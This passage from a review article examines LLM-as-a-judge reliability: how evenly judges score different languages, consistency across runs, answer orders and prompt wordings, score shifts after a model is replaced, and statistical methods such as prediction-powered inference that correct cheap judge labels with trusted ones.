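| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.140 | 0.163 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.151 | 0.184 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The larger Qwen model treated languages less evenly than the smaller one with both prompts, and under seven of the eight strategies for which Mehrabi and colleagues report this measure. It also agreed less with people. Compression may have made the larger model worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't support the idea that larger judges are fairer.

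With the English prompt, Aya scored the languages most evenly of the four judges and agreed with people the least. The translations differed in quality from one language to another, so similar scores for every language would have missed real differences and would not have been a sign of fairness.

Mehrabi and colleagues also report that judges are less stable in low-resource languages. For translations, average scores differed by up to 0.13 points between high-resource languages and 1.60 points between low-resource ones. But the low-resource group contains more languages, which by itself widens the range, and it also contains nearly all the machine translations. For summaries, which involved no machine translations, the ranges were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.51 points.

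### Rankings in three related languages

Even if a judge is stricter in one language than another, it might still rank systems in the same order. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) tested this in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in each language from the same settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, then scored 100 dialogues from each of the six in each language.

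The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar in all three languages, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.70 between any two of them. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report correlations near or below zero and conclude that a judge's assessment of coherence doesn't carry over even between related languages.

Their own numbers cast doubt on this. The main text gives a tau of −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, while the full results give 0.28 for the same pair and no models in reversed order. The average coherence scores give a third answer:

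| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Tau calculated from these averages is between 0.83 and 0.87 for every pair of languages. The order changes only between the top two models, which are practically tied, and between the bottom two. Unless the reported correlations were calculated from a different version of the scores, the judge's coherence rankings were about as stable as its fluency rankings.

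The bottom two show how hard it is to attribute a change in ranking to the judge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.34 in Estonian and 2.63 in Hungarian, and it may write less coherently in Estonian. Chung and Freienthal used the same settings for each language but couldn't keep the quality of the writing constant.

Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian in the same study changed no average score by more than 0.11 points, so GPT-5-mini was far less sensitive to the prompt's language than Aya. In a further test, six judges, including GPT-5.1 and three open models, had to guess the settings behind the Finnish dialogues. Their accuracy differed by less than two points, but this small difference can't settle whether capability matters, because part of the task was nearly impossible. The list of industries included both "gaming" and "games", and the judges picked the right industry only about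 10% of the time.

### Judges trained in several languages

The multilingual judges discussed so far were general-purpose models. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained distilled models specifically as judges, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on grading examples in six languages. GPT-4 had written the English examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi ones. Sonnet also wrote translations of deliberately varied quality, with a score for each.

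The table compares each judge with the Qwen model it started from. The first three columns give accuracy at picking the better of two answers. The first uses English pairs from RewardBench, the second uses a translated version of that benchmark, and the third uses MM-Eval, which covers up to 18 languages and consists mostly of text by native speakers. The last column gives the tau between the judge's ranking of literary translations and a human ranking.

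| Judge | English pairs (%) | Pairs in 23 languages (%) | MM-Eval (%) | Literary translation (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69.4 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 0.15 |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 70.3 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 0.18 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 76.8 | 77.5 | 69.7 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.4 | 80.8 | 68.2 | 0.31 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 85.8 | 71.9 | 0.39 |

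Training helped the M-Prometheus judges most with literary translation, where even the 3-billion-parameter model slightly outscored GPT-4o. This test covers only four language pairs, all among English, German and Chinese, and the judges' training included grading translations. On MM-Eval, the 14-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by five points. The M-Prometheus judges were strongest on safety, questions about language itself, and spotting answers that mix languages, but the original Qwen models were better on ordinary chat.

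The first two columns give a rough idea of evenness. At 14 billion parameters, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 1.6 points to 0.2 after training, but only because accuracy fell by 2.7 points in English and by 1.3 in the others. Developers are unlikely to want a gap narrowed this way. The two benchmarks also average their results differently, so gaps this small don't mean much. A judge could fail badly in one language without much effect on an average over 23.

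Larger judges were more accurate on average. M-Prometheus scored 13 points higher on MM-Eval at 14 billion parameters than at 3 billion. The choice of base model mattered just as much. When Pombal and colleagues applied the same English training to several models, Qwen2.5 7B reached 78.2% on the translated pairs and Mistral 7B reached 64.5%. Aya Expanse 8B reached 73.3%, so a base model with more multilingual training was not necessarily a better start.

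The choice of training text also affected the judge's score on MM-Eval. The judge scored 64.6% when trained on English examples alone, 64.8% with added examples that Sonnet had written directly in three other languages, and 62.8% with added translations of the English examples. Adding the scored translations gave 67.5%, mostly because the judge got better at detecting answers that mix languages.

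### Judges for Russian and Bashkir

A developer who needs only one language could use a judge trained for that language. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems remember long conversations, in Russian and in an English translation. POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, graded the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the English ones. The team had found no single judge whose agreement with humans had been documented in both languages under comparable conditions.

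A linguist reviewed the cases where a judge's verdict differed from a human label and found that POLLUX, the specialized judge, made 77 errors on 1,543 questions (5.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 made 96 (6.2%). This difference could easily be chance, and the two judges graded different answers in different languages, so it is not evidence that POLLUX was better.

The two judges erred in opposite directions. POLLUX was too strict, wrongly failing 37 answers and wrongly passing 21. DeepSeek-R1 was too generous, wrongly failing 11 and wrongly passing 36. POLLUX's errors lowered a system's Russian score by about 1.0 point and DeepSeek-R1's raised its English score by about 1.6, so a system that was equally good in both languages would have appeared 2.7 points better in English. GPT-4.1 mini scored 60.1% in Russian and 62.9% in English when it had the whole conversation in its prompt. If the judges' errors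 on its answers were typical, they would account for nearly all of that gap. Shevtsova and colleagues warn that differences between the judges may explain part of the difference between the languages.

Most small languages, such as Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, have no specialized judge, so a general-purpose one is the only option. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared language models' scores for Bashkir text with those of native speakers. The rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.46 for grammar and coherence, about the same as for the African translations.

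The correlation for language correctness was only 0.16, not significantly different from zero. That result implies a sample of only about 100 ratings, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35. Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that native speakers are still needed for evaluation. But without the same comparison in Russian or English, their figures don't show how much of the shortfall is due to Bashkir.

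### Which languages researchers check

Researchers often check a judge in one language and then rely on it in others. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* covers 33 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge's labels with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but sometimes this was the language where a check was needed least. For example, one team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, and compared it with human ratings only in English.

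Eight of the papers report no check, and three of those used judges on low-resource languages. A study of Nepali used GPT-4o as its only judge and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage. Another study used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated the judge's preferences as the correct labels.

The 33 papers cover only three sub-Saharan African languages (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba) and no Indigenous American or Pacific Island languages. A second judge might expose some errors where human labels are scarce, but 15 of the papers used judges from only one model family.

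Chung and Freienthal recommend having experts label about 100 examples in the target language before relying on a judge. A sample of that size would expose a judge that fails completely, but it is too small to measure modest differences between languages. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 answers in English and 80 of 100 in Swahili, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point difference is about ten points.

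## Does a more capable model grade more consistently?

A more capable model usually changes its verdict less often when the order of two answers is swapped, especially on hard questions. Capability has less effect on whether a model gives the same verdict each time at temperature zero, and the results for reworded prompts are mixed. Capability doesn't prevent grades from shifting when a provider replaces a model, because the new version can be much stricter or more lenient.

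### Repeated runs

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each label the same items three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, they picked the better of two conversations or declared a tie. The alpha columns measure agreement among each model's three runs. The accuracy columns average a model's accuracy on consistent summaries with its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

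| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, one run (%) | Majority of three runs (%) | Random sampling off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier say that newer and larger models are more reliable. Their results fit the claim about newer models but not the one about larger models, since the steadiest judge, Qwen3 32B, has less than half as many parameters as the least steady one. The steadier judges were also more accurate, which suggests that capability helps, but even Qwen3 32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. When the judges rated summaries for fluency, all three were unreliable, and Llama was the steadiest.

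Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, seem to have found that more capable models grade less consistently. They ran 12 models five times each at temperature zero and compared verdicts such as "harmful" or "not harmful" across runs. Gemma 2 9B repeated its verdicts more often than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. But every model repeated its verdicts at least 95.5% of the time, so the differences were under five points. The small models had also passed earlier tests of accuracy and formatting that most models of their size failed.

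The two results don't conflict, mainly because of the temperatures. Suppose a judge gives "first answer" a probability of 0.6 and "second answer" 0.4. At temperature zero, it picks the first answer every time. A temperature of 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.66 and 0.34. Three runs would then all agree only about a third of the time:

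0.66³ + 0.34³ ≈ 0.33

The judge is equally unsure in both cases, but at temperature zero its uncertainty doesn't show.

The tasks differed too, since choosing between two conversations is often less clear-cut than deciding whether a text is harmful. The choice of measure explains little of the gap, because if the two labels were equally common, 95.5% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.91, still far above any alpha in *Rating Roulette*.

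Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off random sampling makes a judge less accurate, but the loss they report is only 0.2 to 0.7 points. That is no more than one standard deviation of the single-run scores, so it could be chance. Taking the majority of three runs made a larger difference, adding 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Judges still vary a little at temperature zero, because tiny differences in how the hardware calculates can change a close choice. Norman and colleagues repeated their tests three to five times at that setting with 17 of their judges. On MT-Bench, alpha between runs ranged from 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.992 for Qwen3 8B, one of the least accurate judges. On JudgeBench, the rank correlation between a judge's repeatability and its kappa with the correct labels works out at about 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few judges.

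The software used to run a model can affect its consistency more than the choice of model does. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries twice with the same prompt. The two ratings matched on 99.8% of summaries when they called the model directly at temperature zero, but on only 68.4% when they ran it inside an agent harness, a program that sent it 50 items at a time and gave no control over temperature.

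### Swapping the answers

Norman and colleagues also showed their judges each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives results for some of the judges. Repeatability is the alpha between runs, and the flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench (%) | Flip rate, JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
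| Qwen3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.041 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.015 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
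| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Qwen3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when rerun, but it had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. If the order of the answers sways a judge once, the same order will usually sway it again, so the two results are compatible, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. Someone who checked this judge only by running it twice would miss the bias and conclude that the judge was excellent.

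A judge can have zero position bias even if many of its verdicts depend on the order of the answers, because equal numbers of flips towards the first and second answers cancel out. GPT-5.4 mini comes close to this. It had much less bias than GPT-5.4 (0.013 against 0.083) but changed its verdict slightly more often on MT-Bench and nearly twice as often on JudgeBench. Position bias matters most when comparing two systems over many items, but a researcher who will use the individual labels should be more concerned with the flip rate.

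(The published bias figures don't quite fit their definition. A stable verdict gives one win to each position, so only flipped pairs can create bias, and a judge's bias should be at most half its flip rate. Qwen3 8B's bias is about equal to its flip rate. Norman and colleagues may have reported the gap between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice as large, or ties may have affected the calculation.)

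Within a model family, the more expensive models often had less bias. Bias fell steadily from Claude Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002, compared with 0.125 for Flash, although Pro could use up to 128 reasoning tokens and Flash could use none. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had about the same bias as their mini versions.

Capability made the most difference on hard questions. From MT-Bench to JudgeBench, GPT-4o mini's flip rate tripled, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40% and those for GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 fell slightly. Answer order may have less effect on JudgeBench for a judge that can solve the questions, because one answer in each pair is wrong. In MT-Bench, the two answers can be equally good, so order may affect even a capable judge's choice.

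On JudgeBench, judges with higher kappa changed their verdicts less often when the order of the two answers was swapped, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 across the 17 judges. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. But weak judges could have given the same wrong verdict in both orders, and often they changed their verdict instead.

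Norman and colleagues also report that verbosity bias has almost disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, small or large. This is hard to believe, because people chose the longer answer about 70% of the time in the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. A judge that agreed with people on 83% of those pairs, and whose errors were unrelated to length, would choose the longer answer about 63% of the time, which would give a clearly positive correlation. The near-zero figures may result from how the calculation combined the two answer orders, so they are weak evidence that judges ignore length.

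### Rewording the prompt

Two studies of prompt wording reached different conclusions about model size, and in both, the detailed results are less clear than the conclusion.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made three small changes to each grading prompt: they added typing errors, inserted line breaks, or replaced a few words with synonyms. They then analysed the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the text being graded takes the student's place, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. The model for a single score is

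P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

where θ is the underlying quality of the text, β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least k, and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Every prompt version has its own α and β values, but a text's θ is the same for all of them.

Choi and colleagues measured stability across versions of the prompt. For each version, they calculated how much estimated quality varied among texts that received the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of these results across versions by their mean. Zero means that the versions were equally precise, and they accept values up to 0.10. The table gives some of the values for two pairs of models.

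| Criterion | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: relevance | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Summaries: coherence | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot answers: helpfulness | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are consistently steadier on text but not on images. The results on summaries mostly support the claim about text, but the larger and smaller Qwen models were each steadier on seven of the 14 text criteria overall. On the verbosity of chatbot answers, the larger model scored 0.74 and the smaller one 0.20.

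The measure also misses uniform shifts in scores, which users would care about. If a typing error made a judge lower every score by one point, the same texts would still be grouped together, and the measure would be zero.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to improve consistency more in large models than in small ones. In a further test on dialogues, Choi and colleagues took an already detailed prompt and added an instruction to reason first. Qwen3 235B became more consistent on four of the five criteria, while Qwen3 30B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less consistent on all five.

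Bellibatlu and colleagues used a more direct measure: how often a judge gives the same label under two wordings of the same instruction. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". They tested 25 judges, nearly all at temperature zero, on 880 items from four tasks. The judges checked facts, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, and picked the answer that people preferred. (This is a corrected version of the study. The team withdrew the first one after reviewers found serious flaws, including a layout that always put the correct answer first.)

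Some disagreement would occur even without rewording, so the team also repeated a prompt unchanged and subtracted:

cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

Among judges that gave the same rating on repeat runs for at least 90% of items, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on coherence and by 3 to 6 points on the other tasks. Most of the difference comes from coherence's five-point scale, which allows more small changes in rating. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the drop on coherence to 7 points.

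Three Qwen3 models were compared to isolate the effect of size. The next table shows how often each model gave the same label when the prompt was identical and when it was reworded.

| Task | Prompt | Qwen3 8B (%) | Qwen3 14B (%) | Qwen3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Identical | 91.2 | 93.0 | 99.6 |
| Facts | Reworded | 85.2 | 88.8 | 95.2 |
| Coherence | Identical | 72.8 | 78.0 | 97.6 |
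| Coherence | Reworded | 56.0 | 57.6 | 70.4 |
| Relevance | Identical | 90.8 | 96.0 | 99.2 |
| Relevance | Reworded | 87.0 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Preference | Identical | 82.7 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Preference | Reworded | 76.9 | 86.9 | 95.4 |

Larger models have higher consistency percentages in every row, but the drop caused by rewording shows no steady trend with size. Bellibatlu and colleagues' conclusion that size doesn't predict stability is therefore true only of the drop. A researcher who only wants labels that don't change would do best with the largest of these models. Unparseable outputs explain part of the smaller models' inconsistency on relevance and preference, but not on coherence, where under 1% of outputs were unparseable.

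The subtraction can even make a noisy judge look good. On coherence, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time when the prompt was identical and 66.8% of the time when it was reworded. This 33-point loss was the largest in the study. In one of its two sets of runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 0.2 points, because its ratings matched just 63.0% of the time even when the prompt was identical. Its ratings under the two wordings matched less often than Llama's. Bellibatlu and colleagues are aware of the problem and don't interpret results from judges this noisy.

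Results in other families are mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label under both wordings more often than the cheaper Flash model on all four tasks. On coherence, Claude Sonnet's labels matched on 82.8% of items, Haiku's on 79.2% and Opus 4.7's on 73.6%, although Opus ran at its default temperature because it doesn't accept a setting of zero. The study includes no OpenAI models and only one family with three sizes, so it can't establish a general rule about size.

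### When the provider replaces the model

Even if a model grades with perfect consistency, scores can change when its provider retires it and another model takes its place. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this in a preregistered study, one whose predictions and methods were recorded before data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The table shows how far each judge's average was above or below the human average, and how well its scores correlated with the human ones.

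| Change of version | Old average against people | New average against people | Shift | Old correlation | New correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

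(Rounding accounts for the one-point discrepancies.)

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. The new versions ranked the essays about as well as the old ones or slightly better, but their scores were closer to the human average in only two cases. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would see scores fall by 133 points, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. Checking the correlation with human scores would not reveal this drop, because the correlation rose.

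Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted kappa with the human scores would also stay the same. It changed in four of the five cases, so checking it would have given some warning, but kappa doesn't show whether a judge has become stricter or more lenient.

A better check is to compare the old and new versions' scores on a fixed set of essays, which requires no human labels. With 20 essays, this would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Scoring the set in advance is best, because an old version can become unavailable without much notice. Access to Sonnet 4 ended partway through the study, before the model had scored the English essays. Researchers who run an open model themselves can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

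### Noise, bias and shared readings

Averaging repeated scores, like taking a majority vote, only removes errors that differ from one run to the next. Suppose a judge's scores are 0.3 points too high on average, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. The first figure is the bias and the second is the noise. If the runs are independent, the typical error of an average over n runs is

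error = √(bias² + noise² / n)

A single run with noise of 0.6 and bias of 0.3 has a typical error of 0.67. Averaging nine runs cuts the noise to 0.6 / √9 = 0.2 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the typical error is 0.36. Averaging more runs can't bring it below 0.3.

In the essay study, variation between runs made up only 7.8% of the total variation in scores. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 16.7%, and differences in how they scored particular essays made up another 14.3%. One or two runs were enough to give every judge a reproducible score. But the study also included four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people, and the best judge came closer to the human scores than the two people came to each other on only one of these sets.

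Averaging several runs can reduce a bias if the cause of the bias varies between runs. Showing each pair in both orders balances out position bias, and using several wordings reduces dependence on any one of them. Using several models should reduce the effect of one model's errors, but only if the others don't make the same ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli of nine leading judges from seven families, whose errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

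The models in the Thai bar exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues overlapped in a similar way, since nearly all of them sided with the two generous examiners against the strict one where the rubric left the grade open. Over all 15 essays, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the three examiners. On the ten essays where the rubric was clear, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. The models therefore looked more reliable overall only because they shared one reading of an ambiguous rule. (They also tended towards the middle. On the three essays at the centre of the dispute, these three models gave an average of 5.9 out of 10, the generous examiners gave 6.9, and the strict one gave 1.3.)

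More capable models didn't agree more with the strict examiner. Eight of the models also took the exam, and the weakest, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored only 8 out of 30 but graded most like the generous examiners. With eight models and so few disputed essays, this is little evidence about whether weaker models lean towards the majority. But it suggests that replacing a cheap judge with an expensive one wouldn't have revealed that a qualified examiner read the rule differently.

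## Can a small set of trusted labels correct cheap ones?

Checking some of a judge's labels against trusted ones can remove errors that the judge makes on every run, which repeating the runs can't do. A few hundred trusted labels are often enough to remove most of the bias from a score, but they improve its precision much less. When the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, even unlimited labels from the judge can replace at most about half of the trusted ones.

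### How a judge can reverse a comparison

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions. System A gets 600 right and System B gets 580. A judge accepts 90% of the right answers from either system. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 580 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 540 | 522 |
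| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 80 | 126 |
| Score from the judge | 62.0% | 64.8% |

B wins by 2.8 points, although it is really two points worse.

A's score is only two points too high because the 60 right answers that the judge rejected nearly cancel the 80 wrong ones it accepted. How well the errors cancel depends on how accurate the system is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with fixed error rates overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. With the judge's error rates on A, the switch happens at a true accuracy of two thirds. A system that is right 30% of the time would score 41%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 83%, so a true gap of 60 points would be measured as 42.

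### Working back to the true rate

The share of right answers that a judge accepts is its sensitivity, and the share of wrong answers that it rejects is its specificity. The observed score combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong ones it fails to reject:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

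The corrected rate for A is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. For B it is (0.648 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.348 / 0.60 = 0.58. Both match the true rates, and A is ahead again. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a J close to 0 turns a small error in any of the estimates into a large error in the result.

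To find the sensitivity and specificity, a researcher has people label some of the answers and compares the judge's labels with theirs. If the researcher does this for one system and uses the same rates for another, the correction divides the gap between their scores by J, which can widen a false lead but never reverse it. In the example, using A's rates for B gives (0.648 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.64, which increases B's lead from 2.8 points to four.

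*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting a judge's labels made the estimate worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and Mistral Large graded them. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, mainly because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting estimate of −0.2 points had an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to show which model was better.

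Fiedler recommends first checking whether J differs between the systems, but shows that passing this check doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in J could easily have been chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

An overall check of a judge can therefore miss what matters for a comparison. The human check that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran on their teacher's labels, for example, works out at only about 89 labels and two disagreements for each of the 36 models, too few to measure each model's error rates. (The same applies to checks on a classifier trained on a model's labels.)

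### The correction has a margin of error

Trusted labels give only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula, where t is the corrected rate, p the observed rate, n the number of cheap labels, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of right and wrong answers in the trusted sample:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

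Adding more cheap labels shrinks only the p(1 − p)/n term, which is about 4% of the total variance for System A with 10,000 cheap labels and 200 trusted ones. The 95% margin of error on A's corrected 60% is ±6.9 points, slightly wider than the ±6.8 the researcher would have got by averaging the 200 trusted labels without using the judge.

In simulations, the usual confidence interval around a judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers, and a tenth of the human votes served as the trusted sample. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could distinguish only models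 whose win rates were far apart.

The formula also shows which answers to have people label. If the judge rarely rejects right answers but often accepts wrong ones, extra trusted labels on wrong answers reduce the variance more than extra labels on right ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers to roughly estimate the error rates, then dividing the rest of the budget based on those estimates. This works only if the researcher can find right and wrong answers without labelling many first.

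### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many predictions from a machine-learning model and few real measurements. For a system's score, it works like this:

1. The judge labels a large number of answers, and the researcher averages the labels. For System A, 10,000 cheap labels give 62%.
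2. People label a small random sample of A's answers, and the judge labels the same sample. Out of 200 answers, the judge would typically accept 16 wrong ones and reject 12 right ones.
3. The researcher averages the difference between the trusted label and the judge's label. Here it is (12 − 16) / 200 = −0.02.
4. Adding this to the first average gives 62% − 2% = 60%.

As a formula,

estimate = average of the cheap labels + average of (trusted label − cheap label)

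The margin of error comes from the same two parts:

margin = ±1.96 × √(variance of the differences / trusted labels + variance of the cheap labels / cheap labels)

If the judge is usually right, most of the differences between its labels and the trusted ones are zero, so their variance is small and 200 trusted labels give a more precise estimate. If the judge is poor, the differences can vary more than the trusted labels do, and the estimate is then less precise than one from the trusted labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by weighting the cheap labels according to how closely they track the trusted ones. If the judge is worthless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate becomes the average of the trusted labels.

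The next table compares the methods on the two example systems, each with 10,000 cheap labels and a separate random sample of 200 trusted ones.

| Method | Margin for A (points) | Margin for B (points) | Margin for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 | ±9.6 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±6.9 | ±8.8 | ±11.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 | ±5.9 | ±7.9 |
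| PPI++ | ±4.9 | ±5.4 | ±7.3 |

All four methods are right on average, but none is precise enough to detect that A is two points better. The researcher would need about 13 times as many labels of both kinds, including about 2,600 trusted labels per system, to bring the PPI++ margin down to two points. Having both systems answer the same questions would usually make the difference easier to detect, because a hard question would then lower both scores.

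The method is valid however good the judge is, as long as the trusted sample is drawn at random from the answers under study and the judge was not trained on it. If people label only the difficult answers, the sample is not random, and the researcher must adjust for this because the judge's average error is larger on those answers.

Old trusted labels are a more common problem. Suppose the 200 labels came from an earlier version of System A that was right only 30% of the time. The judge's error rates are the same, but the old sample has more wrong answers for it to accept, so its average error there is 11 points instead of two. Prediction-powered inference would then put the new version at 51%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity still gives 60%, because those rates don't depend on how many answers are right, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. This advantage lasts only as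 long as the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, and Fiedler's biology results show how badly that assumption can fail.

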